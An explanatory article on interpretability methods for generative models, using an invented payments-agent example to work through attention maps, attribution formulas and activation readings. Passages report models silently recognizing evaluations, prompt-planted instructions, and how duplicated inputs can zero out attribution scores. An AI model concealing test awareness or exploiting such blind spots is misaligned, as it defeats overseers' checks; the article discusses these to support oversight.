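# Attention maps, token attribution and latent-space mapping: what they show about generative models in high-stakes use

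## What an operator needs to know before approving an AI system's action

Attention maps, token attribution and latent-space mapping are three kinds of technique for explaining how a generative AI model arrived at an output. A generative model produces new text, images or sound from patterns it learned in training. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. Attention maps show which parts of the input a model drew on, token attribution scores how much each word contributed, and latent-space mapping turns the numbers inside the model into something a person can read.

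These techniques matter in practice because companies now let generative models act as well as write. A model may issue a refund, change a record or move money, and a person, called the operator, often has to accept, reject or stop the action first. Even a true explanation is useful to the operator only if it helps them check what the system is about to do, and why, while there is still time to stop it.

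### How a model comes to propose an action

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model converts the last token's activation at the final layer into a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

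The model produces an action through the same loop. The developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as one for looking up an account or sending a payment, and the model can then write a tool call, which is a short structured text containing a tool's name and the values to use. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the tool descriptions enter the model as input tokens, so they too can influence what it writes. The call has no effect until another program executes it, since "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. An approval step can therefore come before execution, but not for every tool. Anthropic runs web searches and a few other operations on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the customer sees a record of them.

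Take an invented example. A bank uses a payments agent, that is, a language model that works through a task with tools. The agent reads an invoice for €48,200 from a tile supplier, and an email, apparently from the same supplier, that asks for payment this week. The invoice and the email contain the same account number. The agent writes a tool call that would transfer €48,200 to that account, and the bank's software holds the call until an employee approves it. The employee might ask four things:

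1. Which inputs mattered?
2. Is the output right?
3. What does the model represent internally?
4. What would the agent do if the circumstances changed?

Suppose the employee gets a heatmap, a copy of the input with the influential words shaded, and the darkest shading falls on the account number in the email. If the heatmap is accurate, it shows which parts of the input influenced the agent's action, but not whether the transfer is right. A fraudster may have written both the email and the invoice. In that case the agent has correctly copied a criminal's account number, and only a source outside the model, such as the bank's supplier records or a phone call, will reveal the fraud. The heatmap also doesn't show how the model represents the email. The activations might encode it as a routine reminder, an instruction that overrides the invoice, or a likely scam, and the same digits could be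 dark in each case.

When the account numbers in the invoice and the email match, a heatmap may not show whether the agent compared them. One agent might compare the two documents and pay only when they agree, while another might copy whichever account number it read last. Given this invoice and this email, both would write the same transfer, quite possibly with similar heatmaps. They would act differently only if the numbers differed, which is the situation the employee has most reason to worry about. Repeating the number can also make the heatmap misleading. If a method scores words by deleting them one at a time, the agent can still find the number in one document after the method deletes it from the other. Both copies may then score close to zero, although the agent needed at least one of them to write the transfer.

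### Intent as something a test could refute

The employee probably wants to know what the agent is trying to do. Many researchers avoid talking about intention in machines because there is no agreed theory of it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that can be tested by observing behavior. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

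Ward and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, getting the user to seek help was an intended outcome. The bank could run the same kind of test by telling the payments agent that the invoice has already been paid. If the agent drops the transfer, settling the invoice was at least one of its intended outcomes. If it still proposes to send €48,200 to that account, the employee has found a problem, though the agent may only have failed to take in the new information.

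Behavior alone does not always show what a model intended. In another of these tests, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or it may have recognized them from the start but weighed helpfulness against harm differently in the two cases. GPT-4's answers fit both explanations, which differ in what the model represented.

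A useful definition of intent has to draw on both what the model represents and what it would do in other circumstances. For an operator, intent means what a system will do and what outcome its processing is directed at, stated so that a test could prove it wrong. "The agent is paying because the invoice is due" meets this definition because it implies that the agent will not pay an invoice that someone has already settled. "The agent wants to be helpful" does not meet it until someone specifies which actions it rules out.

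### Three techniques, and the model's own account

An attention map shows the weight a layer gives each earlier token when it mixes information from those tokens into the current one. Image models do the same with patches of a picture. For the payments agent, a map might show heavy weights on the digits in the email when the model writes the account number. A model computes many sets of weights in every layer, so a single map is always a selection or an average. The weights are part of the computation, but researchers have long disputed whether a heavy weight means a large influence on the output.

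Token attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to the output. Some methods use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each token, while others change the input and observe how the output changes. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, uses the second approach. The method generates many altered versions of a prompt, measures how much the output changes each time, fits a simple model to the results and shades the words by their weight. Dehghani applied it to versions of GPT, Claude and Llama without using their internals. Altering the input comes fairly close to testing what the agent would do in other circumstances, but a prompt with a few words missing is a poor substitute for the change the employee cares about, such as two account numbers that conflict.

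A model's latent space is the space of all the activations it could hold, and latent-space mapping covers any method that makes those activations readable. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether a message looks fraudulent. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people or other models then label the features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

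Such descriptions can contain confabulations, which are claims that their source does not support. Anthropic shows one that mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to scoring descriptions by rebuilding the activation from them. A successful rebuild shows that the words hold enough information to identify the activation, but they can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. Even an accurate description may not tell the operator what caused a behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that readings of activations nearly always mention both the relevant concept and the behavior, but almost never state that one causes the other. A reading that mentions the supplier's email and a pending transfer would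 not tell the employee whether the email led to the transfer.

These methods differ from asking the agent why it acted. The payments agent can write next to its tool call that it is paying because the account numbers match, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model generates those sentences through the same next-token loop as the tool call. They justify an output, whereas attribution tries to isolate the inputs that influenced it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also draws this distinction. A natural language autoencoder's text is easy to confuse with the agent's stated reasons because it is also English prose, but a separate model writes it from the activations.

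The descriptions can differ from what the model writes. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found that 16 percent of the time the descriptions suggested the model had recognized the test, although Claude never wrote that it had. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They doubt that anyone has shown this state to be a belief about being tested, because a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way in Anthropic's checks.

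### Convincing, faithful and predictive explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that people often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap because highlighted punctuation would make them wary, but it would contain no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead a judge who is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and such an explanation could mislead the bank employee in the same way.

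Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always reveal a gap between the explanation and the model. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. This is hard to measure because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

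A more practical standard is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the model is right about penguins. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, using explanations the models wrote themselves. On yes-or-no tasks, predictions based on those explanations were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

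The standard has to be looser for longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can rarely predict a whole text exactly, though it can narrow the range of possible texts. A payment order is easier to check than a summary because its amount and account number either match the prediction or do not. How well the predictor would have done without the explanation also matters, so in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) the predictor guesses first without it and then with it, and the explanation's score counts only the improvement.

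Karvonen and colleagues report that Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. When the parameters were named "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

Studies of this kind often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which a change to the input altered the model's behavior than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC measures only how well the predictor ranks cases. An employee who has to approve or reject an action also needs a cutoff score, which even a high AUROC does not provide.

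### Who can see inside the model

These methods all require some access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, a person can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access covers the whole system, including its activations and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Attention maps and activation readings depend on internal information that black-box access does not provide. Deleting or rewording parts of the input needs only black-box access but takes many runs.

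Customers of closed models usually have little more than that. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the interfaces of most widely deployed language models provide at best the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and those of the Claude and GPT-5 families provide none. The bank might consider studying an open model instead, an approach Chlenski and colleagues tested on yes-or-no reading questions across pairs of open and closed models. In the median pair, the open model's leaning toward yes or no accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the closed model's. For the effect of deleting a sentence, the figure was 40 percent, so two models can evidently give the same answer while relying on different sentences.

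Professional testers face the same barrier. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators need a model's activations as well as its raw reasoning, because a model can detect that it is being tested without saying so in writing. A bank that ran an open model on its own machines could apply all three techniques. With a closed model, it can vary the invoice and the email and rerun the agent before anyone approves the transfer, but it depends on the provider for attention maps and activation readings.

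## How attention maps and token attributions are computed

An attention map and a token attribution can look identical on a screen, but an attention map displays weights that the model computes anyway, while attribution scores come from an extra calculation. The choices made in that calculation can determine whether the account number in the supplier's email is shaded dark or left blank.

### Attention weights

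Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In each layer, a transformer multiplies every token's activation by three learned tables of numbers, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, then adds up their values in proportion to how well the keys match:

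Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices containing the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Each key has d entries (64 in the original model). Longer keys tend to produce larger dot products, which make training difficult, so the layer divides the dot products by √d to get the scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 become weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A language model also sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so a token's output cannot depend on the text after it.

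An attention map shows the softmax weights and leaves out V. That omission can reverse the picture. Suppose the three weights above apply to values of very different lengths, where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of its squares:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

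Token A is the brightest on the map but contributes the least. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, credit Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with the obvious fix of multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. This measures how much a token added to an activation, but not whether the addition changed the output. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what remains.

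### From many maps to one

A layer runs the attention calculation several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, uses its own learned tables. The encoder of the original transformer had eight heads in each of six layers, so it produced 48 maps for a single input. Current models have many more. The simplest way to reduce them to one map is to average them, but averaging can hide the head that matters. If one head of eight puts a weight of 0.9 on the account number and the other seven give it zero weight, the average is 0.11.

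Averaging over layers has a further problem. By the second layer, the activation at a token's position already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. They first average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing activation instead of replacing it, and to represent this they mix W with the identity matrix I, in which every token draws only on itself:

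A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies the A tables of all the layers together. Suppose the payments agent's last token puts a weight of 0.8 on the email's account number in layer 2, and the email's number puts a weight of 0.6 on the invoice's number in layer 1. A map of layer 2 highlights the email's number but doesn't show that some of the information at that position came from the invoice. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the path from the invoice through the email to the last token. It then adds up the values for all paths from the invoice to the last token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through a small, similar case and shows that summing over paths and multiplying the tables are the same operation.

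Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which is 0.3 here, compared with 0.12 under rollout. By their count, doubling the prompt length makes rollout take four times as long and attention flow sixteen times as long. Both methods matched the effect of deleting words better than raw weights did, though they warn that both rest on many simplifying assumptions. One is the fixed half-and-half split between old activation and new information. Another is that rollout ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so it has the same problem as in the table above.

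Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on models in which every token can draw on every other. They warned that it will favor the beginning of the input in models that draw only on earlier text, which are the models that concern an operator. A small calculation shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose each of three tokens spreads its weight evenly over itself and everything before it, in every layer. After two layers, rollout attributes 32 percent of the last token's activation to the first token and 24 percent to the second. After twelve layers, the figures are 94 and 5 percent. The first token's share grows even though no layer singles it out, because it can draw only on itself, so whatever rollout traces back to it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can draw on before applying rollout.

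The first token can also be bright for a different reason. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. In many language models, such heads place most of their weight on the first token or a punctuation mark. Researchers call this token an attention sink. If its value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the activation despite the bright spot on the map. If the software hides the sink and rescales the remaining weights, the map overstates the attention on the other tokens. For example, a head that put 0.94 on the sink, 0.04 on the invoice and 0.02 on the email would appear to give two-thirds of its attention to the invoice.

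All of these maps are also the same for every possible output, because the model computes the weights at the last position before the software picks the next token. An employee sees the same map whether they want to know why the agent wrote "pay" or why it didn't write "reject". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) ties the map to a chosen output. It starts from that output's score, passes shares of the score backward through the layers, and combines them with gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each weight. The method discards negative contributions at every step, so words that counted against the chosen output tend to disappear from the map, though an employee checking a payment may need to see those words most.

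### Attention from a picture to its prompt

Queries and keys can come from different sources. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, and in some of its layers the queries came from the translation so far while the keys and values came from the original sentence. Many image generators also use this arrangement, called cross-attention, with queries from patches of the unfinished picture and keys and values from the words of the prompt. For the prompt "a cracked tile on a wooden floor", a heatmap laid over the picture can show how much weight each patch gives to "cracked".

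Such maps often look convincing because the bright area tends to cover the object that the word names. But softmax runs over the words separately for each patch, so a bright patch means that "cracked" received a large share of that patch's weight compared with the other words in the prompt. This can happen because no other word matched the patch. An image generator also refines the picture over many steps, with several layers and heads in each, so the published map is usually an average over all the steps, layers and heads. As with text, the map omits the values.

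Dehghani explains image editors without attention weights, by running the same input picture through the editor many times with different words missing from the instruction. A separate image model measures how much each result differs from the original edit. This shows which words changed the picture, but not where. Most token attribution is also based on testing effects rather than reading weights.

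### Formulas for token attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each token of a prompt x contributes to a number f(x), such as the logarithm of the probability that the agent writes a certain token after x. The methods differ in how they calculate these contributions.

**Leave-one-out deletion** removes one token, runs the model again and records the change:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

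A prompt with n tokens takes n extra runs. Software usually puts something in the gap, and the choice affects the score. Abnar and Zuidema used a token that stands for an unknown word. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replace whole sentences with the token that marks the end of a text, and they compare this with a method called ReAGent, in which a second language model fills the gap with something plausible. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking a single replacement. They average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model finds each one at that place given the rest of the prompt:

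score(i) = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

**Gradient times input** needs no altered prompts. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast f changes when the numbers that represent token i change slightly, and the method multiplies it by those numbers:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This estimates the effect that deleting a token would have if f were linear. One backward pass through the model gives the scores for all the tokens, so the method takes little compute. It fails where the slope of f at the actual prompt poorly predicts how f behaves further away.

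**Integrated gradients** reduces that problem by measuring the slope along a whole path. The path runs from a baseline b, an input that is supposed to contain no information, to the real input x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from baseline to prompt. The formula averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by token i's total change from baseline to prompt. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the total change in f. Walker and Ewetz approximate the integral with 20 steps and use the end-of-text token as the baseline. Pramanik and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline and path. The intermediate inputs are also odd, because a token 40 percent of the way from the baseline to an account number doesn't correspond to any text a person could type.

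**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with an empty prompt and add the tokens in random order. Each time, note how much f rises when token i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. Twenty tokens form more than a million sets, so in practice software samples some of them. These scores also add up to the total change in output, here from the empty prompt to the full one.

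**Local surrogate models** replace the language model with a simple formula that imitates it near one prompt. Dehghani's method, called gSMILE, works this way. A list zⱼ of ones and zeros records which words each altered prompt retains, and Δⱼ is the distance between the new output and the original output. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one set of word meanings into the other, so that swapping "car" for "vehicle" counts as a short move. Prompts that stay close in meaning to the original get more weight, wⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²), where δⱼ is the distance between the two prompts and σ controls how fast the weight falls. gSMILE then looks for the coefficients θ that minimize

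Σ wⱼ (θ₀ + θ · zⱼ − Δⱼ)²

and the coefficient of each word becomes its shade on the heatmap. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes this as mapping everything the model might write onto a single scale of distance. For a payment, that compression loses a good deal. Distance has no direction, so a word that pushed the agent toward paying and a word that held it back can both come out dark. A transfer to a different account may also differ from the original by only a few digits, which a measure of meaning could register as almost no change.

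A method can be called "token attribution" without examining the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the software company Infosys, represents each word of a prompt by a ready-made list of 50 numbers from GloVe, a word-embedding system separate from the model under study. It adds up the lists, subtracts each word's list in turn and scores the word by how much the sum changes. In "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the word "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018. The calculation never uses the language model or its output. Given the same prompt, an agent that pays an invoice and an agent that refuses would get the same heatmap, so these scores can't explain why the agents acted differently.

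### An account number that appears twice

In the payments example, let x₁ be 1 if the invoice contains the account number and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ do the same for the email. If either copy is enough for the agent to write the transfer, its behavior follows the formula

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which is 1 when at least one copy is present and 0 when both are missing. The actual prompt is the point (1, 1), where f is 1.

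Deleting either copy alone leaves f at 1, so the change is 0 for both the invoice's copy and the email's. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also 0 at the actual prompt. Shapley values average each copy's effect over the possible orders of adding the copies to an empty prompt. The first copy added raises f from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1, so x₁ = x₂ = α. The gradient along the path is 1 − α, which averages 1/2, so each copy again gets 1/2. With a baseline that already contained the email's copy, both scores would be 0.

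The surrogate's coefficients depend on which altered prompts it is fitted to and how they are weighted. If all four combinations are included with equal weight, each copy gets a coefficient of 1/2. Suppose instead that a prompt missing one copy counts half as much as the original. If losing both copies doubles the distance between the prompts, gSMILE's weighting rule gives the prompt with neither copy one-sixteenth of the original's weight, and the coefficient falls to 1/7. (gSMILE fits the change in the output, so its coefficients have the same size but the opposite sign.) Dehghani describes the altered prompts in one place as selections of words and in another as prompts with one word removed at a time. If only one word is removed at a time, every prompt still contains the account number, so both coefficients are 0.

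A more careful agent writes the transfer only if it finds the number in both documents, so its formula is f = x₁x₂. Each cell below gives the score of one copy of the number, which is the same for the invoice and the email.

| Method | Either copy is enough | Both copies are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
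| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surrogate, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surrogate, nearby prompts count more | 1/7 | 6/7 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion tests whether the agent would still pay if one copy alone were missing, and the first agent would. A deletion score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored the email. Shapley values divide the credit for the transfer between the copies, and an even split is reasonable for both agents. But an employee who sees 1/2 and 1/2 can't tell whether the agent requires the documents to agree or will pay on the strength of one.

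The averaging in Shilpika and colleagues' score does not help here. When the digits in the email are unknown, the model can infer them from the invoice. Nearly all the weight in the average then falls on the original digits, so the two probabilities in the formula are almost equal and the score is close to 0.

### Scoring generated text

The formulas so far explain one number, but an agent writes many tokens, so someone has to decide which tokens f should cover. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything the model has already written, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Shilpika and colleagues score entire responses in this way. That could be misleading for the payments agent if it writes a paragraph of explanation before the tool call. Most of the sum would then concern the paragraph's wording, and a greeting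 in the email might score highly because it made the agent's tone friendlier. To learn what determined where the money went, the bank should score only the tokens of the account number.

Narrowing the target creates a new difficulty because the agent also draws on its own earlier words. Suppose it first writes "The supplier's account number is on the invoice" followed by the digits, and then copies the digits from its own sentence into the tool call. The invoice influenced the call, but mostly through that sentence. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, computes scores for each output token, discards the scores given to earlier generated tokens and adds up the rest. It therefore misses any influence that reached the output through the agent's own sentence.

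Their alternative, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), keeps those scores. For each generated token, an ordinary attribution method scores all earlier tokens in the prompt and output. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. The rescaled scores become the weights of links in a graph, which run from earlier tokens to each generated token. CAGE then follows the links back to the prompt, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. If A is the matrix of rescaled scores, A(I − A)⁻¹ contains the totals over paths of every length.

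Suppose the agent's sentence has attribution scores of 0.8 for the invoice and 0.2 for the email, and the account number in the tool call has direct scores of 0.1 for the invoice, 0.3 for the email and 0.6 for the sentence. Row attribution uses only the direct scores, so it ranks the email (0.3) above the invoice (0.1). CAGE adds the influence that passes through the sentence, which reverses the ranking, with 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for the invoice and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for the email.

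Walker and Ewetz illustrate the benefit with a model that had to list three of five facts from its prompt. When they applied CAGE to the second and third facts the model listed, it also credited the fact listed first. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used to avoid repeating itself. That may be right, but CAGE would give the same credit if the first fact had a positive score for the later ones for any other reason. CAGE did better than row attribution in their deletion tests. They present it as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

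CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, and both steps can mislead an operator. Setting negative scores to zero removes evidence against the output. If a line in the email such as "our bank details have changed" made the agent less likely to pay, the graph would omit it. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and dropped the rescaling, the totals grew out of control and changed sign from one step to the next. But rescaling turns scores of 0.01 and 0.03 into 0.25 and 0.75, so a token that hardly depended on anything looks as if it had clear sources. If the underlying method is deletion, both copies of the duplicated account number score 0. If the word "urgent" then scored 0.01 and everything else 0, CAGE would attribute the entire account number to "urgent".

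### What HETA and RISE add

Two methods from 2026 address weaknesses in the older formulas. HETA, from Pramanik and colleagues, is for cases in which the gradient is close to zero although the token matters. They give the example of the function log(1 + eᵘ), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs. At u = −6 the function is almost flat. Its slope predicts that raising u to 0 would add about 0.015, but the true increase is 0.69. HETA therefore combines three quantities:

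score(i) = Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γKᵢ)

Mᵢ is a version of attention rollout that counts only paths ending at the token to be explained and multiplies the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, which corrects the fault in the three-token table. Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as token i changes. Kᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the method masks token i. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5.

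Curvature helps less than the example suggests. At u = −6 the function is nearly flat and nearly straight, so a forecast that uses both slope and curvature still predicts an increase of only 0.06. The masking term would catch the effect because it actually changes the input. For the duplicated account number, every term in the bracket is zero. With x₂ fixed, f is a straight line in x₁, so Sᵢ is 0, and masking one copy leaves the output unchanged, so Kᵢ is 0 too. The curvature term that describes how the gradient for x₁ changes with x₂ is −1, which does reflect that the copies can replace each other, but HETA uses only each token's curvature with itself.

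HETA's scores are never negative, so, like gSMILE's distances, they don't show whether a word made the payment more or less likely. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers, and they list running time, memory and long texts among its limitations. An agent's prompt is usually long because it includes tool descriptions, documents and earlier steps.

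Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, deal with repetition directly. Their method, Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation (RISE), scores whole units of the prompt, such as an instruction, a document or an email. The score rests on conditional mutual information, I(Cᵢ; T | rest), which measures how much unit Cᵢ reduces the uncertainty about the output T for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt:

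RISE(i) = I(Cᵢ; T | rest) / (sum of the same quantity over all units + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Mutual information is an average over many cases, so estimating it, unlike computing a deletion score, requires varied prompts or generation steps. A unit that is identical in all of them scores 0, however much the model depends on it.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate their aim with a person who asks the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats it, C says to turn right, and the person turns left. The researchers want A to get the credit and B and C to get almost none. But they prove that two exact duplicates both score 0, since each is superfluous once the other is known. Crediting A alone requires a rule about order, such as giving the credit to the first copy. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, which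 cannot be true when the added text is a copy of one of them. In one of their tests, on the small language model GPT-2, RISE and simple deletion of one unit at a time got identical results on both measures, so the more elaborate definition seems to have made no practical difference there.

Sengupta and colleagues expect RISE to help against attackers who plant instructions in a prompt, because repeating an instruction would no longer inflate its score. But the proof about duplicates also means that a fraudster can bring both scores down to 0 by putting the same account number in a forged invoice and a forged email, and the employee then sees nothing highlighted in either. The researchers also define a score for a group of units taken together, which avoids this. In the payments example, the equivalent is to delete both copies at once, which drops f from 1 to 0 and gives the pair the full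 score of 1. Software can group exact copies of an account number automatically, but it is much harder to know what to group when the second document repeats the first in different words.

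## How a model's internal representations are mapped and read

To find out how the payments agent represents the account numbers it reads, someone has to look at its activations. Because a single activation contains several thousand numbers, any readable version leaves most of them out, and methods for mapping the latent space differ mainly in which information they keep.

### Plots and directions

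The simplest map is a scatter plot with one dot per activation. The bank might collect the activation at the last token of each of 5,000 supplier emails and color each dot by whether the email was fraudulent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Each dot's coordinates are its activation's positions along these two directions.

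The directions along which activations vary most may not be the ones relevant to the question. Suppose the emails' activations vary along three independent directions, with a variance of 9 for topic, 4 for language and 1 for signs of fraud. A two-dimensional PCA plot would keep topic and language, which make up 93 percent of the variance, and drop the signs of fraud. Fraudulent and genuine emails would then overlap on the plot even if the full activations separated them perfectly.

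Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbors together. t-SNE converts the distances between activations into probabilities that they are neighbors, then moves the dots until distances on the page give similar probabilities. UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbors and arranges the dots to keep linked ones close. Both tend to produce separate clusters, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and changing the number-of-neighbors setting can split or merge them. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for adding a new dot, so the employee could not place today's email on the plot without redrawing it.

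In image generators, people can move through the latent space and watch the picture change. Many generators turn a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. To find a direction for smiling, a researcher can average the lists behind many smiling faces and subtract the average for faces that don't smile. If d is the difference, the generator then draws pictures from

z′ = z + αd

for several values of α, and the viewer sees a row of faces with wider and wider smiles. Unlike a scatter plot, this shows that the direction affects the output. It does not show that the direction stands for smiling alone. If most people with glasses in the training pictures are old, a direction for glasses may add wrinkles too.

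### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a direction that separates labeled examples. Its input is an activation h, and its output is a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the fraudulent emails and close to 0 for the genuine ones. If w · h + b is 2 for a new email, the employee sees a fraud score of 0.88. In the example with three directions, a well-trained probe would use only the fraud direction, so it would recover the information that the PCA plot lost.

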